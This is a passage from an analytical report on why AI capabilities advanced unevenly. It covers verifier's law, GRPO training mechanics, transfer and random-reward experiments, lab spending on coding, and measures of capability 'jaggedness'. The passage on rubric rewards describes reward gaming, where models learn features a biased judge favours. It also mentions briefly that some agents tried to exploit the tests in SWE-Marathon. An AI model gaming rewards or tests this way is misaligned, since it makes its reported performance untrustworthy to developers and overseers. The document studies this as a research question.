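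A further test could compare checkable and uncheckable qualities within the same piece of work. AA-Briefcase comes close to this by scoring rubric criteria, depth of analysis and presentation separately on its 91 tasks. If human experts regraded old and new submissions and found that factual accuracy had improved much faster than analysis, the choice of tasks or models could not explain the difference. So far, Artificial Analysis relies on model judges for all three scores, and those judges may be weakest at recognising the qualities that models are least able to produce.

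## Training experiments on why checkable tasks moved first

Scores rose fastest after 2024 in mathematics and coding, where a program can check most answers. Many researchers doubt this is a coincidence, because developers can use the same automatic checks for training. Experiments support part of this explanation, but training with a reliable check helps little unless the model already succeeds occasionally.

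### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), argued that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions that make training easy:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
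5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

Under these conditions a developer can run many training updates, and each one carries a lot of information. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it helps people takes years. Preparing an answer key for a contest problem or a set of tests for a program can also make the task easier to check. Karpathy similarly argued in November 2025 that AI does well on tasks it can "practice".

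The history of benchmarks is a poor test of this law. Wei cites the many solved benchmarks as support, but also observes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they meet the first four conditions. Most famous solved benchmarks would therefore be checkable even if the law were false. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every solvable, checkable task, but gives no general deadline, so an unsolved task can't refute it. Training experiments are a better test because researchers can change the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same.

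### One training update

Many of the public experiments use a form of RLVR called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two reach the right answer. The checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. GRPO then calculates

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation.

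Each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training makes tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. A limit, typically 20%, keeps each update small. If a token in a passing attempt had a probability of 30% before the update, it gets no further push once it reaches 36%.

The method rewards every token in a passing attempt, including mistakes the model recovered from. Over thousands of problems, useful steps appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, so training reinforces them overall.

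If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight pass. When each attempt has a chance p of passing, the chance of such a wasted group is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

That is 10% when p is 25%, but 92% when p is 1%. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore removed problems that a weak model solved in at least 15 of 16 attempts and problems that a strong model never solved.

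In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) studied what happens when a model never solves a task, using three small models and artificial tasks that combine several simple operations. Some models could perform every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning did not help them. After a modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the operations, they succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

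### Transfer from mathematics

If training on mathematics improved every other skill equally, checkable domains would not pull ahead. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how far gains carry over by training Qwen3-14B, an open model, on mathematics alone. With reinforcement learning, its score rose from 13.0% to 55.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, barely changed. Another copy, trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, reached 52.0% on the AIME, but its score fell to 21.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval.

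Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, took mathematics problems from the same collection and trained both Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. A further Qwen run added 5,000 coding problems. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma, before | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
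| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Mathematics training raised Qwen's scores on programming, science and planning tests but lowered Gemma's. On tool use, it lowered Qwen's scores and raised Gemma's. Transfer therefore depends heavily on the starting model. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

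Some apparent transfer may also come from how researchers test the untrained model. After training, Qwen3-14B scored 65.4% on ACPBench in the study by Huan and colleagues and 66.1% in the later one. But it scored 10.7% before training in the first study and 54.3% in the second, so the measured gains were 55 and 12 points. An untrained model can lose many points by giving answers in the wrong format, so learning the format then looks like better planning.

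### Training on several domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 checkable problems from each of six domains, first separately and then together. Mathematics, coding and science scores improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved little without training on the same kind of problem. Training on all six domains together generally worked at least as well as training on a single domain.

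The contrast was clearest on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. The researchers' 7-billion-parameter model, trained on all six domains, scored 39.4%. Three other models built from the same base, but trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1.0% or less. On the 2024 AIME, all four scored between 15% and 18%. Zebra puzzles are as easy to check as contest mathematics, so a checker alone was not enough, and the models also needed suitable training problems.

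Training on harder mathematics problems also confined the gains more to mathematics. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept mainly the difficult mathematics problems, the AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on HumanEval, the test of short Python functions, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

RLVR might teach a model to solve new problems or only make its rare successes more frequent. Researchers try to tell which by giving the original model many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the original models could already reach the solutions that trained models produced, and that training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

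Later results are more mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B up to 1,024 attempts per problem, before and after mathematics training:

| Test | One attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

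Training clearly improved the first attempt, but the AIME scores at 1,024 attempts are weak evidence about new abilities. Each exam set has 30 questions, and the fall on the 2024 set and the rise on the 2025 set are both differences of only two questions. Also, 1,024 random guesses among the 1,000 possible answers would include the right one about 64% of the time. The gain on BoxNet is larger and is stronger evidence of new abilities.

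Other experiments found both patterns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after training, and the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. By contrast, *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information, and the trained agent scored higher with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective, and the resulting model solved three AIME problems that neither the original model nor a GRPO-trained copy had solved. No finite number of failures proves that a model could never have solved a problem, so even the last two results could reflect very rare successes becoming common.

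Model size may matter too. In the six-domain study, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its trained version on the AIME at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter one never did. Results for small models may therefore understate what RLVR adds to frontier models, which are probably much larger still.

Whether training teaches a model anything new matters less for benchmark records, most of which allow one attempt per problem. A model that goes from solving a problem once in ten tries to nine times in ten will score much higher either way.

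### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training with random rewards sometimes improves a model's performance, which should not happen if the checker drives improvement. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blamed contamination in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. When they gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. On a newer test, neither model could complete any problem. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers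 quickly reduced it.

Contamination can't explain every case, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also used newly generated arithmetic problems. It compared two versions of the open model OLMo 2, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one with a little extra training on selected, task-focused text. Both learned from the same attempts, with the same random rewards. When the earlier version wrote the attempts, it gained an average of 0.6 points, while the later version gained 4.5. In one run the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but gains that large were rare.

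The prompt can supply useful information when the reward does not. Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When the prompt also included an instruction to reason about a mathematics problem, training with random rewards raised the model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Training seems to have made the model more likely to use mathematical skills it already had.

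The checker therefore contributed less to some published gains on MATH-500 than it appears to have. But correct rewards matter on clean tasks. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), two kinds of reward unrelated to correctness left accuracy on logic problems at 37.4% and 32.2%, close to the starting 34.4%.

### Rewards from models and rubrics

Developers can replace the checking program with another model. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) did this for medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education, where experts had written reference answers but a program could not match differently worded answers to them. A judge model compared each answer with the expert's, and training on its judgments produced models that beat much larger open ones. This extends RLVR to free-form answers, but only for questions with a settled answer.

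Conversation has no reference answer, so developers often use a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and then scores new ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared this with a checker by training copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each. The scores are percentages, and the last column is how often a judge preferred the model's replies to those of an early GPT-4:

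| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on chat without reference answers produced nearly the same gains on MATH500 and HumanEval as training on mathematics with a checker, which is a serious problem for a simple version of Wei's law. The checker had a clear advantage only on the AIME, the hardest of these tests. However, about 1,000 prompts were enough to produce most of the gain on checkable tests, so the training may mainly have brought out skills the model already had. The experiment doesn't show whether a reward model would work as well over the much longer training that frontier models receive.

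A rubric falls between a checker and an overall impression. The reward is the share of points that a judge model awards, and GRPO compares it with the rewards of the other replies in the group. A group gives no training signal when all its replies get the same score, but partial credit makes this less common among eight replies.

It also makes the judge's errors more influential. Suppose four replies score 0.50 and four score 0.52 because the judge slightly prefers headings. The standard deviation is only 0.01, so GRPO gives the lower-scoring replies an advantage of −1 and the higher-scoring ones +1, and the model learns to add headings. Random errors mostly cancel out over many replies, but a consistent bias keeps rewarding the same feature. Raising the score without doing the task better is called reward gaming.

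Yin and colleagues found that models wrote longer replies as their training prompts became more open-ended, which may be a sign of gaming. After adjusting for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still led the checker-trained one by 77.0% to 62.8%, so longer replies don't explain most of its advantage. But models supplied both the training rewards and the final judgements, and the adjustment can't remove other biases they share. Automatic checks are not immune to gaming either, since some agents tried to exploit the tests in SWE-Marathon.

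### Rival explanations

The abundance of text and code for pretraining is the best-supported alternative explanation. In the six-domain study, the domains that improved most easily were also the most common in pretraining data. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo 2 that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. In their best runs with the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other reached 55% because pretraining had prepared it to learn far more.

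This explanation mostly complements the one based on verification. Pretraining makes occasional successes possible, and the checker identifies them. Developers can also use checkers to add to the data, by generating millions of coding or mathematics examples and discarding those that fail. Breunig's *2025 in Review* credits such synthetic data with much of that year's progress in AI coding.

Mathematics and code are also easily written as text, the format that language models handle best. GPT-4o completed more than twice as many OSWorld tasks from a text description of the screen as from screenshots, so format affects how well models perform. But zebra puzzles are pure text, and models without suitable training still failed them.

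Within a domain, models often master tasks in order of their difficulty for people, as when they mastered school mathematics before research problems. This pattern is much less reliable across domains. Most people can read a clock and few can solve AIME problems, but models mastered the AIME first. Comparing models with people shows why this order is surprising but does not explain what caused it.

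### Slow progress on checkable tasks

Clock reading is the hardest case for the verification hypothesis to explain. A program can even score how many minutes off an answer is, so the task meets all five of Wei's conditions. In late 2025, models had nearly mastered the AIME but still failed most of ClockBench.

A lack of initial successes doesn't obviously explain the lag. GPT-5 scored 8.4% on ClockBench, and if every clock were equally hard, about half of all groups of eight attempts would include at least one pass. The real share may be lower, because some clocks are much harder than others. Researchers could test the cause by giving a model as much RLVR on generated clocks as on mathematics. If it quickly learned to read clocks, the lag probably came from too little training on them. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be its vision encoder or the way it uses the encoder's output.

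Training with a checker can also fail to improve an agent. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did not improve a small web agent's score on tasks where expert demonstrations had raised it by 30 points. Scores on GDPval, which tests professional work, rose quickly even though no program checks the answers. Developers may have trained on similar work graded by human or model judges, or skills learned on checkable tasks may have transferred.

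Benchmark results alone can't show how much of the acceleration after 2024 came from having a checker and how much came from the effort companies put into using one. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up even though it is scored automatically, and Epoch AI points out that companies had deliberately targeted mathematics and programming, where progress did speed up.

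## Lab investment, commercial demand and benchmark attention

AI companies' choices about what to work on seem to explain part of the unevenness, but mathematics improved very quickly without much commercial demand. If companies had worked as hard on clock reading as on code, models might have learned to read clocks much earlier. No company publishes how it divides its training effort between domains, so the evidence comes from what companies buy, what their customers pay for, and how one company's models differ from another's.

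### What companies buy for training

Reinforcement learning requires a steady supply of tasks, most of which developers have to make from scratch. It also requires training environments, the software in which the model acts, such as a working copy of a shopping website. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. Tasks and environments for code and mathematics came first and were still the most plentiful. By early 2026, demand was growing for coding and for office work such as filing expense reports, while one interviewee thought mathematics "might be shrinking".

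Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that coding environments were in the greatest demand. They believe some buyers acquired defunct start-ups just for their private code, which can be turned into training tasks. Public code yields few tasks for its volume. One automated pipeline produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed changes to GitHub projects, a yield of less than 5%.

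A typical task costs $200 to $2,000, and training a model on it uses about $2,400 of computing, by one supplier's estimate. The purchase price is often less than the computing cost. It is also a poor measure of effort in mathematics, because most mathematics problems need no environment and are cheap to write.

Estimates of total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending in the tens of millions a year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) gives about $500 million a year for the six largest Chinese labs, but that covers all their business with American data-labelling firms. None of these figures is broken down by domain, so outsiders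 cannot compare spending on a domain with its rate of progress.

### Demand for coding

Businesses spent $34.0 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, 44% of the $77.3 billion they spent on AI applications, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). The figures come from Menlo Ventures, which surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers and built its own model of the market. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, a leading seller of coding tools.

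In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许 reports that analysts at SemiAnalysis estimate coding also brings in more than 70% of frontier labs' API revenue, the money they earn from customers who connect their own software to a model. The article gives inconsistent figures for coding's share of all tokens, with nearly half in its headline and 70% in its summary.

AI use is concentrated in the same part of the economy. More than 60% of American computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with about a quarter of all firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Even at large companies keen on technology, SemiAnalysis finds that most of the heavier spending is in engineering and data science departments.

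AI companies also use their own models. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about once a month. A company that writes a lot of software would have good reason to improve its coding models even if it had no outside customers for them.

### Which came first

Menlo's figures imply that businesses spent about $4.4 billion on AI coding in 2025, roughly half what they spent on chatbots. By that November, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the revenue therefore came after the steep rise in scores and can't have caused it, although AI companies may have invested because they expected the revenue. Rojas describes the opposite effect, in which Anthropic's early lead on coding benchmarks won customers who then built their tools and review processes around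 its models.

Commercial demand does not easily explain progress in mathematics, which improved about as fast as coding even though these figures show no comparable market for it. Cheap problems, easy checking and prestige are more likely reasons. Purchases of mathematics tasks may also have declined just before the year in which models helped settle several famous conjectures, but that decline is one person's impression, and mathematics could have received a smaller share of a much larger budget.

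Office work fits the investment explanation better. One founder told Barber and Denain that enterprise workflows would "explode this year", and the best score on APEX-Agents then roughly tripled. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports scores of 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 69% for GPT-6 Astra on a test of business workflows. Suppliers expected the spending before these scores appeared, so the scores can't be the only reason for it.

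Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, so companies tend to spend money on tasks where models are about to improve anyway. This makes the effect of spending look larger than it is, even if spending does speed up progress.

Easy measurement could also drive both spending and progress. Stanford HAI finds that AI raises productivity most in structured work with easily monitored outputs, and cites a 26% gain in software development. If customers pay for the work that developers can most easily train on, spending and scores will rise together even where neither causes the other.

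### Comparing companies within a domain

Companies prioritise different domains, so comparing their models on the same domain helps separate the effect of those priorities from the nature of the domain. If only one company's models are unusually good at coding, the nature of coding can't explain their advantage.

Coding has been central to Anthropic's data purchases, while OpenAI has spread a larger data budget over more areas. Claude's results on Epoch AI's domain indices, Math-ECI and SWE-ECI, are consistent with this difference. In most generations, Claude models did better on software engineering and worse on mathematics than their general ECI would predict, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The lead in software persisted, but the gap in mathematics had nearly closed by May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math-ECI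 within one point of their general score.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, scores higher in math than in software engineering. Lee gives it a general ECI of 166, a Math-ECI of 170 and a SWE-ECI of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower general ECI, 164, but a higher SWE-ECI, 167.

These differences are small. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software corresponds to a horizon about 1.5 times as long, or about two months of progress at the recent pace. Computer use trailed software by about two years in 2025, so differences between companies are much smaller than some differences between domains. Investment may still matter a lot, but comparing the leading companies can't show its effect because they all prioritised code.

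The domain indices can't show which domain improved faster either. Suppose models progress from school mathematics to research mathematics while their general ECI rises by 20 points. Epoch's method then places the research problems about 20 points above the school problems, however much harder they are for people. If the same models improve only from poor to mediocre at another skill, the method also places those two levels about 20 points apart, so both domain indices rise by 20 points. As Epoch AI explains, the indices can still reveal a sudden jump in one domain, or a company's models moving from below to above expectations.

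Other tests show a less clear leader in coding. In Artificial Analysis' September comparison, Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% lower cost per task. On GDPx, the November test of professional work, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly led in software engineering, while Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading. But GDPx averages only about 19 tasks per field (206 tasks across 11 fields), so a single task can move a field's score by five points.

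Kan and colleagues also found that models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses, as we would expect if a company's data and priorities carry over from one model to the next. But safety filters can produce a similar pattern. Gemini probably led in biology partly because filters blocked fewer of its answers.

Google's record also shows that spending on training tasks does not fully explain benchmark scores. Kourabi and Patel think that Google used relatively little computing power for Gemini 3's post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Google's launch table still showed the model leading on nineteen varied benchmarks. Better pretraining apparently raised many scores at once.

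### One general ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns across all the companies together. It applies principal component analysis to a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The method gives each benchmark a weight w and calculates

component score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where s₁ to sₙ are a model's benchmark scores relative to the average. It chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. It then finds a second set of weights, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

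The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, between 0.19 and 0.30, so a model that scores high on it is good at nearly everything. The second component has weights of both signs:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
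| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball falls | −0.28 |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model one unit above average on the first four and one unit below on the last three would score 2.36 on this component. A model one unit above average on all seven would score only 0.58. The component is therefore highest for models that are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

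Epoch's essay offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on very different tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else, fits the contingent view. Early large language models fit the deep view because training on ordinary web text let them beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

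If the order in which domains improve is contingent, a slow domain may lag simply because nobody has paid to improve it. Developers could do little to change that order if its causes are deep.

The Claude component slightly supports the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. But the component is only borderline significant compared with random data. Epoch included models with as few as eight scores and estimated the missing ones from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model were often other Claude models, the estimates would have exaggerated what Claude models have in common. GPT-4o mini is weak at advanced mathematics but is also among the least Claude-like models, so the component is not a clean contrast between skills. The pattern has also changed since then, with Claude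 Fable 5 scoring higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 in mid-2026.

Companies' purchases of specialised training tasks may be better evidence for the contingent view, although companies might buy them even if the resulting skills transferred widely. Epoch suggests checking whether scores on a benchmark unlike anything in the training data follow the general component. Such a benchmark is hard for outsiders to identify because they don't know what is in that data. WeirdML is perhaps the closest existing example, and the evidence from it is mixed. Its weight on the general component, 0.26, is about the same as that of FrontierMath's main set, but its scores did not start rising faster when reasoning models arrived.

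### Benchmarks that few people run

Companies also choose which tests to report. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) classified 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used. After 2023 the companies adopted many new tests of mathematics, programming and multimodal reasoning, but none of commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension, although researchers had published some.

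More attention can make a domain look slower when progress is measured by counting solved benchmarks. By August 2025, 27 of the 52 benchmarks were solved, meaning that at least one of the companies had reached 80%. Many of these tested common sense or reading, and few tested coding. By this count, coding would have ranked among the slower domains, largely because companies kept replacing old coding tests with harder ones. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 23 had come out in 2024 or 2025, and the other two tested video understanding.

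A benchmark can also appear to stall because nobody tests new models on it. Suppose the best models start at 50% on two benchmarks, and their odds of success triple every year on both. After two years they can score 90% on either. But if nobody has run the second benchmark for a year, its highest published score is still 75%. ClockBench may be a real example, since its highest published score predates the strongest models of late 2026.

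Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tried to fill such gaps by running eight models on 54 benchmarks. The computing cost more than $300,000, which helps explain why most papers and model releases report only a few popular tests. For 39 of the benchmarks, they also compared the best score at publication with the best score now. These gains don't measure how fast models improved, because some benchmarks had been out for years longer than others. Progress was uneven within coding, as models still struggled to make existing software run faster despite improving quickly on other coding tests. A program can time such speedups and customers would pay for them, so easy checking and demand were not enough to ensure quick progress.

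Faulty tasks can also be mistaken for a lack of progress. When reviewers examined the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected roughly a third as broken. All four GAIA2 tasks they reviewed were impossible because the converted version never triggered the events that the checker required. Popular benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified have had several audits, but similar faults in a rarely used benchmark could hold scores down for years without anyone noticing.

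## Whether capability profiles are becoming more even

Several abilities that trailed in 2025 had caught up on their best-known tests by late 2026. Whether this means capability profiles are becoming more even depends on how evenness is defined. The available measures disagree, and some would show convergence whether or not it was happening.

### Three meanings of convergence

Profiles could converge in three ways: a model's abilities could become less spread out relative to people's, weak and strong domains could improve at similar speeds, or weak domains could trail strong ones by fewer months.

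The gap in ability between two domains can shrink even as the lag grows, where the lag is how long ago the leading domain was at the trailing domain's current level. Suppose the time horizon in domain A used to double every three months but now doubles every twelve, while domain B has a shorter horizon that doubles every six months. Over the next year, A's horizon doubles once and B's doubles twice, so the ratio between them halves. But A once made those same two doublings in six months, and B takes a year, so B's lag grows by six months.

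The lag can also shrink while the ratio stays the same. If A's horizon is 16 times B's and both double every four months, B is 16 months behind. If both then start doubling every two months, the ratio is still 16, but the lag eventually falls to eight months. Because AI progress sped up after 2024, shorter lags alone are weak evidence that profiles have become more even.

Similar speeds, such as METR found for computer use and software in 2025, don't close a gap either.

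### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure the spread relative to people. For each task, they compare the model's score x with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a human group:

z = (x − μ) / σ, limited to the range from −3 to +3.

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all tasks. J is 0 for a model that is two standard deviations better than people at every task, and also for one that is two standard deviations worse.

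In their two-task worked example, the mean human score is 6.24 out of 15 on the AIME (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 (standard deviation 22.8 points).

| Model | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between their z-scores. It fell by 0.6 because the model gained 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.30 in mathematics.

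But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve in mathematics. A perfect AIME score is +2.50, so it could have gained at most 0.51. The two gains are much closer when measured by the odds of success, which rose 2.6-fold on the AIME and 4.3-fold on the puzzles. A model with full marks on both tests would get a J of 0.47, no matter how much better it was at mathematics than at puzzles.

J also depends on which group of people is used as the baseline. People qualify for the AIME through an earlier contest, so the mathematics baseline is a group of strong students. Most adults would score close to zero. If they were the baseline, both Gemini models would reach the limit of +3 in mathematics, and their J values would be 2.01 and 1.26.

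The limit of ±3 stops one vastly superhuman score from dominating the index, but it can also hide a growing gap. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 1 above them in vision. The index counts the 4 as 3, so J is 1. If a later model is 10 above in mathematics and 3 above in vision, both scores count as 3 and J falls to 0, although the gap has grown from 3 to 7. J is 0 for any model that reaches the upper limit on every task. The researchers acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile or using a measure based on medians instead. They present the Gemini figures only as an illustration, and two tasks can't show whether a model's whole profile became more even.

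Scores from a human intelligence test give a better idea of the starting point. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave 2024 models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, on which people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. GPT-4o scored 141 in verbal comprehension, 150 in working memory and 58 in perceptual reasoning. Those scores give a J of about 2.7, close to the maximum of 2.8 for three tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 in perceptual reasoning, and its J is about 2.0. Running the same tests on late-2026 models would show how J has changed, although the tests could not measure any improvement on GPT-4o's working memory score, which was already at the top of the scale.

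### One set of tests on six Gemini models

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote nine harder tests and ran them on six Gemini models. Four of the tests show the main pattern (scores in percent):

| Model | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures | Completing a pattern | Finding what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46 | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 | 28 | 36 | 55 |
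| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 69 | 62 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 95 | 92 | 84 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 97 | 80 | 80 |

Both algebra tests use balanced scales to show the relative weights of several shapes, and the model has to work out what would balance another scale. One version describes the scales in words and the other shows them in pictures. The gap between the versions grew from 15 points to 33, then disappeared by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 38 of 39 questions correctly on each. This is unusually direct evidence that a visual skill caught up with its text equivalent, because the mathematics was the same in both versions. However, scores are now too close to the maximum for the tests to detect any difference that remains.

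Models improved more slowly at spotting what is missing from an image, such as an essential piece of an object. The odds of success rose 3.4-fold from the first model to the last, compared with nearly tenfold for completing patterns. The paper calls this kind of visual organisation "largely stagnant". That description fits the models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the score has since risen from 53% to 80%.

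These results also show how saturation can look like convergence. Across all nine tests, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 19 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 97% on seven of the tests, including perfect scores on all four working memory tests. The highest scores had little room left to rise, so the measured gap narrowed as the lower ones improved. A later model could be far better at working memory and still get the same scores on those four tests.

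The same problem affects comparisons between models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found "strong frontier convergence" on many tasks from an older leaderboard for open models and interpreted it as a sign of saturation.

### What correlations can show

Epoch AI looked at whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

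These figures suggest that abilities tend to rise together, but not that they rise equally fast. Suppose three successive models score 20%, 60% and 95% in mathematics and 10%, 11% and 12% in vision. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, even though mathematics gained 75 percentage points and vision only 2.

Data that span many years also inflate the correlations, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. For ordinary correlations, if a linear trend in release date explains a share R of the variation on each of two improving benchmarks, then

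correlation = R + (1 − R) × r,

where r is the correlation that remains after removing the trend. If R is 70% and r is zero, the correlation is still 0.70, about what Epoch found between categories. Epoch itself warns of this effect. Its data for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, so high correlations with that benchmark are unsurprising.

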